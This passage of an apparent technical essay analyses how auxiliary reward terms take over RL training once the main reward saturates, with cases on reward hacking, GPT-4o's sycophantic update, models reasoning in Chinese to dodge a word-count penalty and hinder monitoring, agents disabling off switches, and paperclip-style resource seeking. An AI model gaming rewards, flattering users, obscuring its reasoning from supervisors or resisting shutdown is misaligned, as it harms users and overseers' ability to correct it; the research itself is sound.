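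| Add A only after P levels off | A rises soon afterwards | A rises, and P may fall a long way | Little or no takeover, if P levels off high enough |
| Drop groups with only right answers | A rises more slowly | Little change | Little change |
| Drop groups with only wrong answers | Little change | Little change | A rises more slowly or not at all |
| Lower λ, without dividing by the standard deviation | P levels off higher | Takeover stops below some weight | Takeover becomes less likely |
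| Compare the weighted sum with that of a P-only run | Higher, with little loss of P | Higher, even if P collapses | Often lower |

Sorting prompts by success rate requires only records of each prompt's results over time, not new training. It also allows for mixed causes, since one run can have saturated prompts and prompts the model almost never solves at the same time. In the 800-step brevity runs, answers shrank far more on easy problems than on hard ones. This favours saturation as the explanation, although harder problems may also need longer answers.

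Adding A late works best as a test alongside runs that add it at the start and halfway through training. If saturation is the cause, A should begin its main rise at about the same point in the early and halfway runs, when P levels off. If A is easier, it should start rising soon after it is added in each run. A rise after a late introduction doesn't prove saturation, because an easy term could also take over when training starts from a good policy, as Theorem 1 shows. The plateau also has to be high, because a model that levels off at 5% accuracy has stopped improving but still rarely succeeds.

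Dropping uniform groups tests whether normalisation makes the auxiliary term grow, but a designer should drop all-success and all-failure groups in separate runs. If both are dropped at once and the term stops growing, the cause could equally be saturation or scarce success. Dropping groups also leaves fewer responses per update, so each run should sample extra prompts to replace them.

Changing λ under ordinary GRPO can be misleading, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight in groups where only the auxiliary reward varies. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on negative answers with the 1.7B model, and every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers. Smaller weights only delayed the collapse. Lowering the weight should have more effect without that division. In the fixed-budget example, performance stops at 1 − λ, so halving the weight would halve the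 lost performance. If the auxiliary term is instead easier than the task, the policy should abandon the task only when the weight is above some threshold.

The weighted sum should be compared with its value earlier in the same run and with its value in a run trained on P alone. When the 1.7B model collapsed under weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its weighted sum rose from 0.06 to 0.12 but remained below the 0.28 of the run trained on P alone. Both comparisons should use the training prompts and sampling settings, because a policy can earn more on the problems it trained on while earning less on a test set.

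## When the growth of an auxiliary term does harm

Knowing why an auxiliary term grew doesn't tell us whether its growth did harm. Arora and Zanette wanted shorter answers and got them with little loss of accuracy, while most of the models that Li and colleagues rewarded for negative answers stopped solving the problems. Many cases are harder to judge because the true goal includes qualities that neither the main reward nor the auxiliary term measures.

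### When a reward ranks two policies the wrong way round

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the definition that Li and colleagues later applied to combined rewards. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ could be the expected return under the true goal and J₂ the expected return under the proxy. Ties don't count, so a proxy may fail to distinguish two policies without being hackable.

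Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. Suppose the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either always or never cleans a given room, this reward is unhackable, meaning it never scores a worse plan above a better one, though it sometimes scores them equally. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic, worth 1 point to the owner, above cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.

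Even the two-room reward becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns a reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while cleaning only the kitchen earns nothing and is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stationary policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected return is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Two non-constant linear functions that never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders over such a large set must have the same contour lines.

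Language models sample their responses, so almost any reward of the form P + λA is hackable in this sense. That makes the definition a poor test of whether harm has occurred. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They cite earlier experiments in which optimising hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. They suggest ignoring pairs of policies whose true returns differ by less than a small ε.

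*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more easily applied test that uses a base policy for comparison, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the base policy. For a model that already has users, the natural base policy is the version they had before.

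Ties in performance matter for auxiliary terms because they become common once the performance term saturates. For example, two versions of a tutor might solve the same number of problems. The designers also value clear explanations but don't measure them.

| Tutor | Correctness P | Brevity A | Clarity, unmeasured | P + 0.1A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains each step | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
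| Gives the bare result | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.04 |

Both versions score equally on correctness, so the brevity term decides between them, and it favours the one the designers like less. Earlier in training this would matter less, since raising P from 0.5 to 0.95 adds more reward than brevity can at this weight. If the longer answers contained mostly repetition, the same brevity term would favour the version the designers prefer, but the growth of A would look the same.

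### What happens to qualities that nobody measures

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens to qualities missing from a reward. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. A robot optimises a proxy that depends on only some of them. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another.

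One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy covers only the first two. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, and no score can fall below zero. Suppose diversity and well-being start high, and the system raises revenue and engagement equally.

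| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but the true total rises only until the four scores are equal. This fits another result in the same paper. Near the starting point, increasing the proxy brings real improvement if the proxy covers the attributes that currently provide the most benefit per unit of resources, and if the robot wastes none. Revenue and engagement meet the first condition at the start but stop meeting it midway.

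Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. Their main theorem is that, under two conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, however low.

One condition is that, for any given level of value, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the world stays possible and acceptable. This holds, for example, if costs and benefits add up across attributes, each attribute costs at least some minimum amount to raise, and its benefit per unit of cost falls towards zero as the attribute grows. The other condition is that at least one unmeasured attribute can fall far enough. In the table, no score can go below zero, so the loss stops at 14.1.

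The theorem also assumes that the proxy keeps rising with each attribute it covers and that the robot optimises it fully. A saturated performance term breaks the first assumption. If correctness were the only reward and every answer were already right, sacrificing clarity for more correctness could not increase the reward. If an auxiliary term can still rise and competes with clarity for the same tokens, sacrificing clarity can increase the reward. The theorem therefore suggests why harm might begin only after saturation, although real training usually stops long before the full optimum.

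### Why a saturated measure is a poor alarm

Designers often monitor the performance score to check whether an auxiliary term is doing harm. If the term's weight is small, the score can't fall far at the optimum of the combined reward, but this limit doesn't apply to qualities the score doesn't measure. On a test of 500 problems, an accuracy of 98% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a designer would probably notice a fall to 95%. But if the test doesn't measure clarity, adding more problems wouldn't help detect a fall in clarity.

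The score may have been a good guide earlier. A tutor that can't solve a problem usually can't explain it either, so correctness and clarity rise together while the tutor is learning to solve problems. Once it solves nearly all of them, its explanations can get better or worse without changing the score. A correlation that designers measured early in training can therefore disappear without warning. The score is then least useful for detecting harm at the stage when designers most need to detect it, because the auxiliary term accounts for most of the update.

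Even a fall in P can be hard to interpret, because the designers may have accepted some loss of accuracy when they chose λ. Detecting harm requires a measure that still varies and that training doesn't reward, such as how people who haven't seen the reward rate the explanations.

### A preference among equally correct answers

An auxiliary term that breaks ties can also be useful. Gwak and Ritter trained Qwen3-1.7B on the 30 AIME 2026 problems without giving it the right answers. Responses earned the main reward by matching the group's majority answer, and the small auxiliary term ranked the responses within that majority.

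One version of the auxiliary term favoured responses that the model produced with more confidence. Another favoured responses in which the model's uncertainty about each next token varied widely over the whole text but changed smoothly from one stretch to the next. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2026, two other mathematics tests and one science test.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
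|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 38.6% |
| Agreement only | 25.5% | 39.6% |
| Agreement and random scores | 26.0% | not reported |
| Agreement and confidence | 27.5% | 37.8% |
| Agreement and uncertainty pattern | 27.6% | 39.6% |

For the smaller model, adding the uncertainty pattern raised the average by 2.08 points compared with training on agreement alone. The gain over the untrained model was 1.68 points, because training on agreement alone slightly lowered the average. The larger model gained nothing from the uncertainty pattern and lost accuracy with the confidence term.

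More than half of the 2.08 points came from AIME 2026, which had also served as training material. The difference there was seven correct responses out of 150. On the other three tests, the average gain was 1.22 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 2.85. The interval reflects variation between problems but not between training runs, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Gwak and Ritter also shuffled the auxiliary scores among the responses in each majority. This kept the size and spread of the rewards but removed their connection to the quality of each response. On the three mathematics and science tests for which they give results, the average was 31.6% with agreement alone, 33.5% with shuffled scores and 33.8% with the real ones. Shuffled scores produced almost 90% of the gain from the real ones.

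Scores drawn at random produced only about a fifth of the gain on the same tests, though they should have had a similar effect if any variation in reward helps a model keep learning from unanimous groups. Chance differences between runs may explain much of the pattern.

An experiment without reinforcement learning gives stronger evidence that such preferences can help. The same small model learned to imitate 2,967 correct solutions to older AIME problems. Giving more weight to solutions with the favoured uncertainty pattern beat equal weighting by 1.93 points (interval 0.44 to 3.44) when each of the four tests counts equally in the average. If each problem counts equally instead, the gain is 0.98 points (interval −0.30 to 2.29).

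Judging by these accuracy figures, the uncertainty pattern didn't harm the small model and may have helped it. Its effect on reasoning quality is less clear. Before training, a language model judged correct responses for soundness, completeness, consistency and relevance. For the 1.7B model, responses chosen by the uncertainty pattern lost to randomly chosen correct ones more often than they won, by 7.7 percentage points. Responses chosen for confidence won more often than they lost, by 13.2 points. Because these ratings were made before training, they don't show that training made the reasoning worse, but designers who want well-explained solutions would need to check whether it did.

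### Shorter answers and longer answers

Rewarding short responses and rewarding long ones have both caused problems. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) studied reward models, which learn to predict which responses people prefer. It found that their scores correlated strongly with length across three sets of preferences, drawn from human ratings of long answers, votes on a technical forum and artificially generated conversations. Length can therefore act as an auxiliary term that nobody chose, with an unknown weight. Training on such a score can reward padding even when users want helpful answers.

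Designers of models that reason at length before answering had the opposite worry. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models on mathematics, and one of them also on programming, while varying the strength of several length controls. In many of their comparisons, accuracy rose with average length up to a peak, then levelled off or fell.

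The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, which scored 24.7% with a length penalty, using about 6,600 tokens per answer, and 19.5% without one, using more than 12,000. The pattern was weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, which did at least as well without a penalty as with the best one.

When a model's answers are longer than the length at which accuracy peaks, brevity and accuracy can improve together. Below that length, shortening answers lowers accuracy, so a brevity term that had been helping starts to do harm at the same weight. Each point in these comparisons comes from a separate training run, so they don't show a single run passing the peak. In the collapsed brevity runs of Lee and colleagues, though, a single model's answers did become much shorter and much less accurate.

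Nohara and colleagues also explain why longer answers can be less accurate. For each problem, they sampled many responses and recorded whether the most common answer was right. This measure, which they call mode accuracy, kept rising with length even where the accuracy of individual responses had levelled off or fallen. With the longest reasoning, individual responses differed from the most common answer more often.

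A designer who watched only mode accuracy would conclude that longer answers were still improving the model. But a user who asks only once might be better off with shorter reasoning, because the same increase in length can raise mode accuracy while lowering the accuracy of a single response.

Neither figure shows whether people can supervise a model by reading its reasoning. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examines two qualities that matter for this, comparing three efficiency training methods on three reasoning models. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and monitorable if an outside observer can use it to spot relevant behaviour. As the paper's title indicates, efficiency training doesn't always cause the harm that some researchers feared.

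The paper reviews earlier results, which were mixed. One study found that a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability. Another predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this in toy tasks, using a penalty on reasoning above a fixed length. Each study tested only one penalty, so the disagreement could be due to the form of the penalty or the choice of tasks.

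In the study with the word-count penalty, models also learned to exploit it by reasoning in Chinese. Written Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a simple word counter would probably count very few words. If so, the models could avoid much of the penalty without saving much computation, and supervisors who don't read Chinese would find their reasoning harder to follow. This is a clearer case of harm than shorter reasoning in the same language, because the word count no longer reflects the saving that designers want.

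### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model was too sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It also changed how the model used memory and introduced newer data. OpenAI believes the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user ratings can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI presents this as an early assessment and doesn't report an experiment that removed one change at a time.

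The checks before release missed the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

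The case fits the definition of hacking fairly well if we treat those release measures as the proxy, because the update did better on them but OpenAI came to prefer the earlier version. It also fits the comparison with a base policy, if we take the earlier version as the base and accept OpenAI's judgement that it was better. We can be less certain that the training reward also ranked the two versions the wrong way round, because OpenAI doesn't say what each version scored.

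The account also gives no evidence that the primary reward had saturated. Adding a new term changes the total reward immediately, so training can shift towards that term even if the primary reward still has plenty of room to rise. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.10 points above a flattering one, and user ratings score it 0.40 points below. The candid answer's total reward is 0.02 points higher if the ratings have a weight of 0.2, but 0.02 points lower if the weight is 0.3.

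Saturation could still have contributed, since an already capable model may often produce several answers that the primary reward scores almost equally. To show this, OpenAI would need records from training with fixed reward weights in which sycophancy rose mainly after the primary reward levelled off.

### How creature metaphors spread from one personality

The other case is less serious but better documented. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to "Nerdy", a personality users could select. Its instructions were to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor, and a separate reward encouraged that style during training.

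The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions may account for some of this difference, since they asked for playful language.

OpenAI then compared the Nerdy reward's scores for responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the responses with these words tended to score higher. This is good evidence that the reward favoured creature words, although its designers hadn't intended it to.

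The evidence for how the habit spread is more indirect. Training applied the reward only with the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without those instructions. OpenAI suggests that later training reinforced the habit, because developers reuse some of a model's responses as examples for it to imitate. A search of such examples for GPT-5.5 found many with goblins and gremlins. This makes the explanation plausible, but OpenAI doesn't describe a comparison run that left out only the Nerdy reward.

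Three simplified policies illustrate the definition of hacking. The first never mentions goblins, the second mentions them only in the Nerdy personality, and the third mentions them everywhere. The Nerdy reward gives the third policy a higher score than the first, so if OpenAI would prefer the first, this pair meets the definition. But the reward scores the second and third equally, because it applies only to Nerdy responses. The habit could therefore spread to other conversations without being rewarded there. The model generalised it, and the Nerdy reward didn't penalise the spread.

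How much harm this did depends on the threshold ε. OpenAI says one goblin in an answer could be harmless or even charming, but the repetition became distracting. It therefore retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words even more often than its predecessor. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its programming tool.

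This account also doesn't show that the main reward had saturated. OpenAI doesn't say how it combined the Nerdy reward with the others or whether correctness had levelled off when the creature words spread. Sorting the tasks in its comparison by the model's success rate could help test for saturation.

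## What an agent does after it has finished its task

Saturation can happen within a single attempt as well as over a whole training run. A robot that has delivered its box may keep running for another ten minutes, but it can't earn any more task reward in that time. Any other terms in its reward then determine what it does.

Once the agent has finished its task, each option is worth λ times the auxiliary reward it would still bring. Multiplying every option's value by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the best behaviour is the same whether λ is 0.001 or 0.5. A small λ limits how much task reward the agent gives up before finishing, but it gives no protection afterwards. The agent has already collected P by then, so any harm is to things that P doesn't measure.

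### Penalties for changing the world

A designer can't list everything a robot shouldn't break, so some rewards include a general penalty for changing the world. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose one called attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. The reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is

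R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

where R is the task reward. The other two parts are

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| and SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The sums run over a set of other goals. Turner and colleagues generate each goal by giving every state a random value between 0 and 1. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could earn on goal i if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty adds up how much the action changes the reward the agent could earn on each goal, compared with doing nothing for one step. Dividing by the scale makes the result independent of the units used to measure reward on those goals.

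Suppose there are two such goals. If the agent does nothing, it could still earn 10 on the first and 2 on the second. If it pushes a crate into a corner, it could earn 7 and 3. The penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 10 + 2 = 12, so at the paper's default weight of 0.67, the push lowers the agent's reward by 0.67 × 4/12 ≈ 0.22 points.

The penalty counts a gain in ability as much as a loss because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour in one of their small grid worlds, although none of those goals described the side effect to avoid.

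After the task, R is zero for every action. Doing nothing has zero penalty, and no action can have a negative penalty, so an AUP agent can do no better than to stand still. Most designers would want this behaviour, but it depends on the penalty comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

The penalty can also stop the agent from finishing its task. In most of these grid worlds, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode. The agent then can't pursue any other goal, so the penalty equals its scale, λ, and the net reward is 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never went to the goal.

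### The vase on the conveyor belt

An impact penalty compares the current state of the world with a baseline state. One natural baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) designed a small environment to show what can go wrong with this baseline. A conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps.

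The vase is broken in that baseline, so an agent that saves the vase and leaves it safe receives a penalty for the difference on every remaining step. The agent can stop the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

To illustrate the incentive with simplified numbers, suppose the agent saves the vase on the first step and loses 1 point for each step on which the vase's state differs from the baseline. Suppose also that putting the vase straight back limits the difference to three steps. The last column uses a stepwise baseline, which replaces only the agent's latest action with doing nothing. Under this baseline, the agent loses 1 point for each action that changes the vase's fate.

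| Plan | No penalty | Baseline of never acting | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Save it and leave it safe | 50 | 30 | 49 |
| Save it and put it back | 50 | 47 | 48 |

Without a penalty, the last two plans earn the same reward. A penalty measured against the baseline of never acting is meant to make the agent careful, but it makes the agent prefer to put the vase back, which destroys it. At w points per step, the two plans earn 50 − 20w and 50 − 3w, so putting the vase back is better for any positive w, however small. Above about 16.7 points per step, the agent would do better not to save the vase at all.

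Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and reported the best result. One penalty measured how many more steps the agent would need to reach other states. With the baseline of never acting, this penalty still produced offsetting. A version that penalised only making states unreachable did not. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so this version didn't penalise it and the agent had nothing to offset.

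With the stepwise baseline, every penalty tested left the vase safe. Turner and colleagues got the same result with AUP, but a variant that used never acting as its baseline put the vase back. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent once for saving the vase, when it earns the reward. Standing still afterwards adds no penalty, while returning the vase would add more.

Using the starting state as the baseline also prevents offsetting here, since the vase was intact at the start, but it creates a different problem. In another test, a belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi makes the starting state unreachable, so several penalties led the agent to take the plate away, although this didn't help it reach its own goal.

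### What the stepwise baseline gives up

A one-step comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, so the immediate comparison shows little damage. When the vase later breaks, it also breaks in the new baseline, because doing nothing wouldn't save it by then. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, starting from both the state after the action and the baseline state. This requires a model of the environment, and their experiments used a perfect one.

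The one-step comparison can greatly underestimate an action's effect. Suppose the agent will be shut down unless it disables an off switch within two steps, and an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues use, disabling the switch at once is worth 250 points on that goal. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next. The penalty for disabling it is therefore 1 point, although disabling it is worth 250 points more than accepting shutdown. Their model-free version of AUP failed this test, while the version that simulated later steps passed.

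A stepwise baseline also does not penalize harm that would occur if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Following the road would be a better default, but such a default is hard to define for every task.

Offsetting is sometimes desirable. If a robot opens a door to carry something through, its owner may want it to close the door again. A stepwise penalty gives the robot no reason to do so, and a penalty on every change discourages it. The robot can't tell from the penalty term alone whether the open door was a side effect to undo or, like the rescued vase, the result its owner wanted.

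The evidence for all this comes from very small worlds. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports that AUP also works in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, with little extra computation and without performing worse on the task.

### Novelty bonuses that keep paying

Some tasks give reward so rarely that an agent acting at random never finds it. Designers then often add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. One simple bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state. It equals 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. Even 0.01 is enough to decide between two actions if neither can earn more task reward.

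*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a bonus suited to video games, where an agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. One neural network with fixed random parameters converts each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar screens. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with rare rewards, agents averaged 8,152 points when trained with this bonus and 2,497 without it.

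Burda and colleagues also watched what these agents did after collecting all the task rewards they could get reliably. The agents often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that the agents rarely experienced such moments because they are hard to survive. This is close to a direct observation of saturation within an episode, but they don't report how often the behavior occurred or how it changed as the bonus faded.

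Normalising the bonus could have prolonged the behaviour. The bonus is divided by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its returns, to keep it on a consistent scale. If that estimate falls as the game becomes familiar, the division partly restores the shrinking bonus, much as group normalisation enlarges a small auxiliary term.

Some bonuses needn't fade. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that they can fail to distinguish what the agent hasn't yet learned from what is random and can't be learned. A bonus for failing to predict the next screen, for example, could keep an agent watching television static forever. When Burda and colleagues tried such a bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so the agent couldn't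 predict which room it would be in. It averaged only 400 points, so it was pursuing the easier reward before it had finished the task.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that this problem can affect even optimal agents. At startup, their agent can either find out whether an alarm will ever ring, after which a display stays dark, or skip that answer and keep the display on. The display shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. Under one common count-based bonus, every optimal policy over 64 or more steps skips the answer and plays with the display. A standard reward for surprising observations has the same effect. The proof concerns optimal policies in an environment built to expose the problem, so it doesn't show how often trained agents behave this way.

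Ending the episode when the agent finishes the task would remove the idle period, but a steady bonus could then make the agent put off finishing. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of b points per step, continued forever, is worth 100b points. If finishing earns 1 point and stops the bonus, the agent does better by never finishing when b exceeds 0.01.

### Experiments on limiting the bonus

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the distraction with a simple map, where the agent earns 1 point for every step it spends at a goal at the top. In every episode, objects appear in random places along a corridor at the bottom, so they stay novel. Over five random seeds, agents trained with the bonus from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone. This is probably because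 they explored the corridor without ever finding the goal, so here too the bonus interfered before the task was finished.

EIPO trains one policy on the task reward alone and another on the task reward plus the auxiliary reward. It raises the weight on the task reward when the second policy earns less task reward than the first, and lowers it otherwise. On the map, this weight fell while the agent was searching and rose after it had found the goal.

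Chen and colleagues then compared the methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five seeds per game. They report the probability that a run with one method scores higher than a run with another.

| Comparison | Probability that the first scores higher |
|---|---|
| Fixed bonus against task reward only | 0.49 |
| EIPO against task reward only | 0.65 |
| EIPO against a steadily reduced bonus | 0.59 |

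The fixed bonus helped in some games and hurt in others, so on average it made almost no difference. In games where the bonus had helped, EIPO did about as well as the bonus with normalised task rewards, so EIPO's overall advantage didn't come from doing worse in games that need exploration.

In most games, EIPO put more weight on the task reward as training went on, as we would expect if exploration becomes less useful once an agent can earn that reward. In some games it did the opposite. In *Carnival*, the score jumped near the end of training as the weight on the task reward fell, which suggests that the agent had reached a plateau that more exploration could overcome. An agent may stop improving because it has finished the task or because it hasn't found the rest of it. The averages don't separate these cases, so they can't show how much of EIPO's benefit came from preventing distraction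 after success.

Later results for EIPO are less favourable. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, tested it on 29 simulated robotics tasks, replacing the novelty bonus with hand-designed rewards for useful movements. EIPO beat training on the task reward alone but not training on the hand-designed rewards alone. The policy trained on the task reward was often poor, so requiring EIPO to match it was a weak safeguard. When they instead used a policy trained on the hand-designed rewards as the reference and simplified data collection, their method had a 62% chance of beating that policy.

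*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a language-model search agent that earned an extra 0.1 points for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved. Training on the task reward alone expanded the range of problems the agent could solve more than training with the bonus did. The comparison is uneven because a hardware conflict stopped the run with the bonus at step 700 of 1,000. The bonus also had little to add because the untrained model already searched in many different ways.

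A bonus doesn't always compete with the task. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) analyses a task in which an agent must reproduce a sequence of symbols, and each correct symbol lets it continue. The total from any non-negative bonus based on what the agent has seen so far can't fall as the agent gets further, so the best policy for the task also earns the most bonus. The paper proves that, when the agent earns task reward for each symbol, no weight on such a bonus changes which policies are optimal.

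### A finite goal without a stopping point

An agent with no auxiliary term may also keep acting after it seems to have finished. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that limiting an AI's goal to a fixed number of paperclips wouldn't necessarily limit its use of resources. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of one chapter, describes an agent that wants only ten paperclips. After making them, the agent can't be completely sure it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted or its memory may be wrong. If it values a slight increase in certainty more than stopping, it will keep going and may build ever more equipment for this purpose.

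Turner recounts an older example from Marvin Minsky, in which an AI told to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the whole Earth into computers to raise its chance of success. This goal is also finite, but it puts no limit on the resources the AI might use to pursue it.

The argument's three main premises are that the agent never becomes fully certain of success, that further effort carries no penalty, and that the agent always chooses the action with the highest expected value. It also needs two less obvious assumptions. The agent must be able to correct a shortfall or make spares, because recounting the paperclips doesn't by itself make success more likely. Its objective must also depend on whether the paperclips exist, not just on whether it has received a reward for them. In the vase experiment, the agent receives its 50 points once and can't change that later, so this reward gives it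 no reason to return and check.

Suppose the agent is 99% sure it has succeeded, success is worth 1 point, and each round of counting and repairing halves the remaining chance of failure. The first round adds 0.005 points of expected value, the second 0.0025 and the tenth about 0.00001. If effort carries no penalty, every round is still worth doing.

If each round carries a penalty of 0.0001 points, the agent stops after six rounds. This penalty is an auxiliary term, and the agent stops for the same reason that effort moved to the auxiliary term in the fixed-budget example. Here the designer wants the shift away from a nearly saturated goal.

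How soon the agent stops depends on both the penalty per round and how quickly its estimated chance of failure falls. Reducing the penalty to 0.0000001 points per round raises the number of rounds from 6 to 16. If the chance of failure instead fell more slowly, from 1% to a half, a third, a quarter of that value and so on in successive rounds, the same reduction would raise the number from 9 to 315.

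A more serious objection is that the penalty on resource use may not cover everything the agent uses. An agent penalized only for its own working time could build another machine to do the checking, and one penalized only for electricity could take up people's time. A penalty on every kind of resource would be safer but is about as hard to specify as a general impact penalty.

Instead of maximising, a satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with at least a 99% chance of producing ten paperclips. Once it reaches that threshold, it does not need to count the paperclips again. The threshold must be realistic, however, because requiring 99.9999% certainty could bring back much of the checking.

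Even with a sensible threshold, a satisficer may stop but has no reason to prefer stopping. A plan that covers the country with paperclip factories is also acceptable, because it has at least a 99% chance of producing ten paperclips. An agent that can modify itself or build other agents might also create a maximiser, since that could be an acceptable way to reach the threshold. Turner proves that tendencies to gain power arise under a wide range of decision procedures, not just optimal ones, when changing the procedures' parameters can redirect them towards different goals. This makes it doubtful that giving up maximisation is enough to prevent these tendencies.

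A designer could combine the two replies by telling the agent to choose, from the plans with at least a 99% chance of success, the one that uses the fewest resources. That rules out the factories if the total includes the land, materials and labour they would use. It would also favour stopping over building a maximiser if the total includes whatever the maximiser would later consume.

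## Guarding by changing weights, scales and caps

The simplest guards keep the sum P + λA and change one of its parts. A designer can lower the weight, cap how much a term can add to the reward, change how the training algorithm scales rewards, or make the weight depend on the model's results. Each guard helps with only some causes of an auxiliary term's growth, and group normalisation undoes several of the guards.

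### Lower and decaying weights

Lowering the auxiliary term's weight helps both when the main objective saturates and when the auxiliary term is easier to improve, as long as training trades the two terms at the declared rate. In the fixed-budget example, cutting λ from 0.1 to 0.01 means P stops rising at 0.99 instead of 0.90. Designers who want the auxiliary term to have more influence early on can instead let the weight decay, for example linearly to zero over the run.

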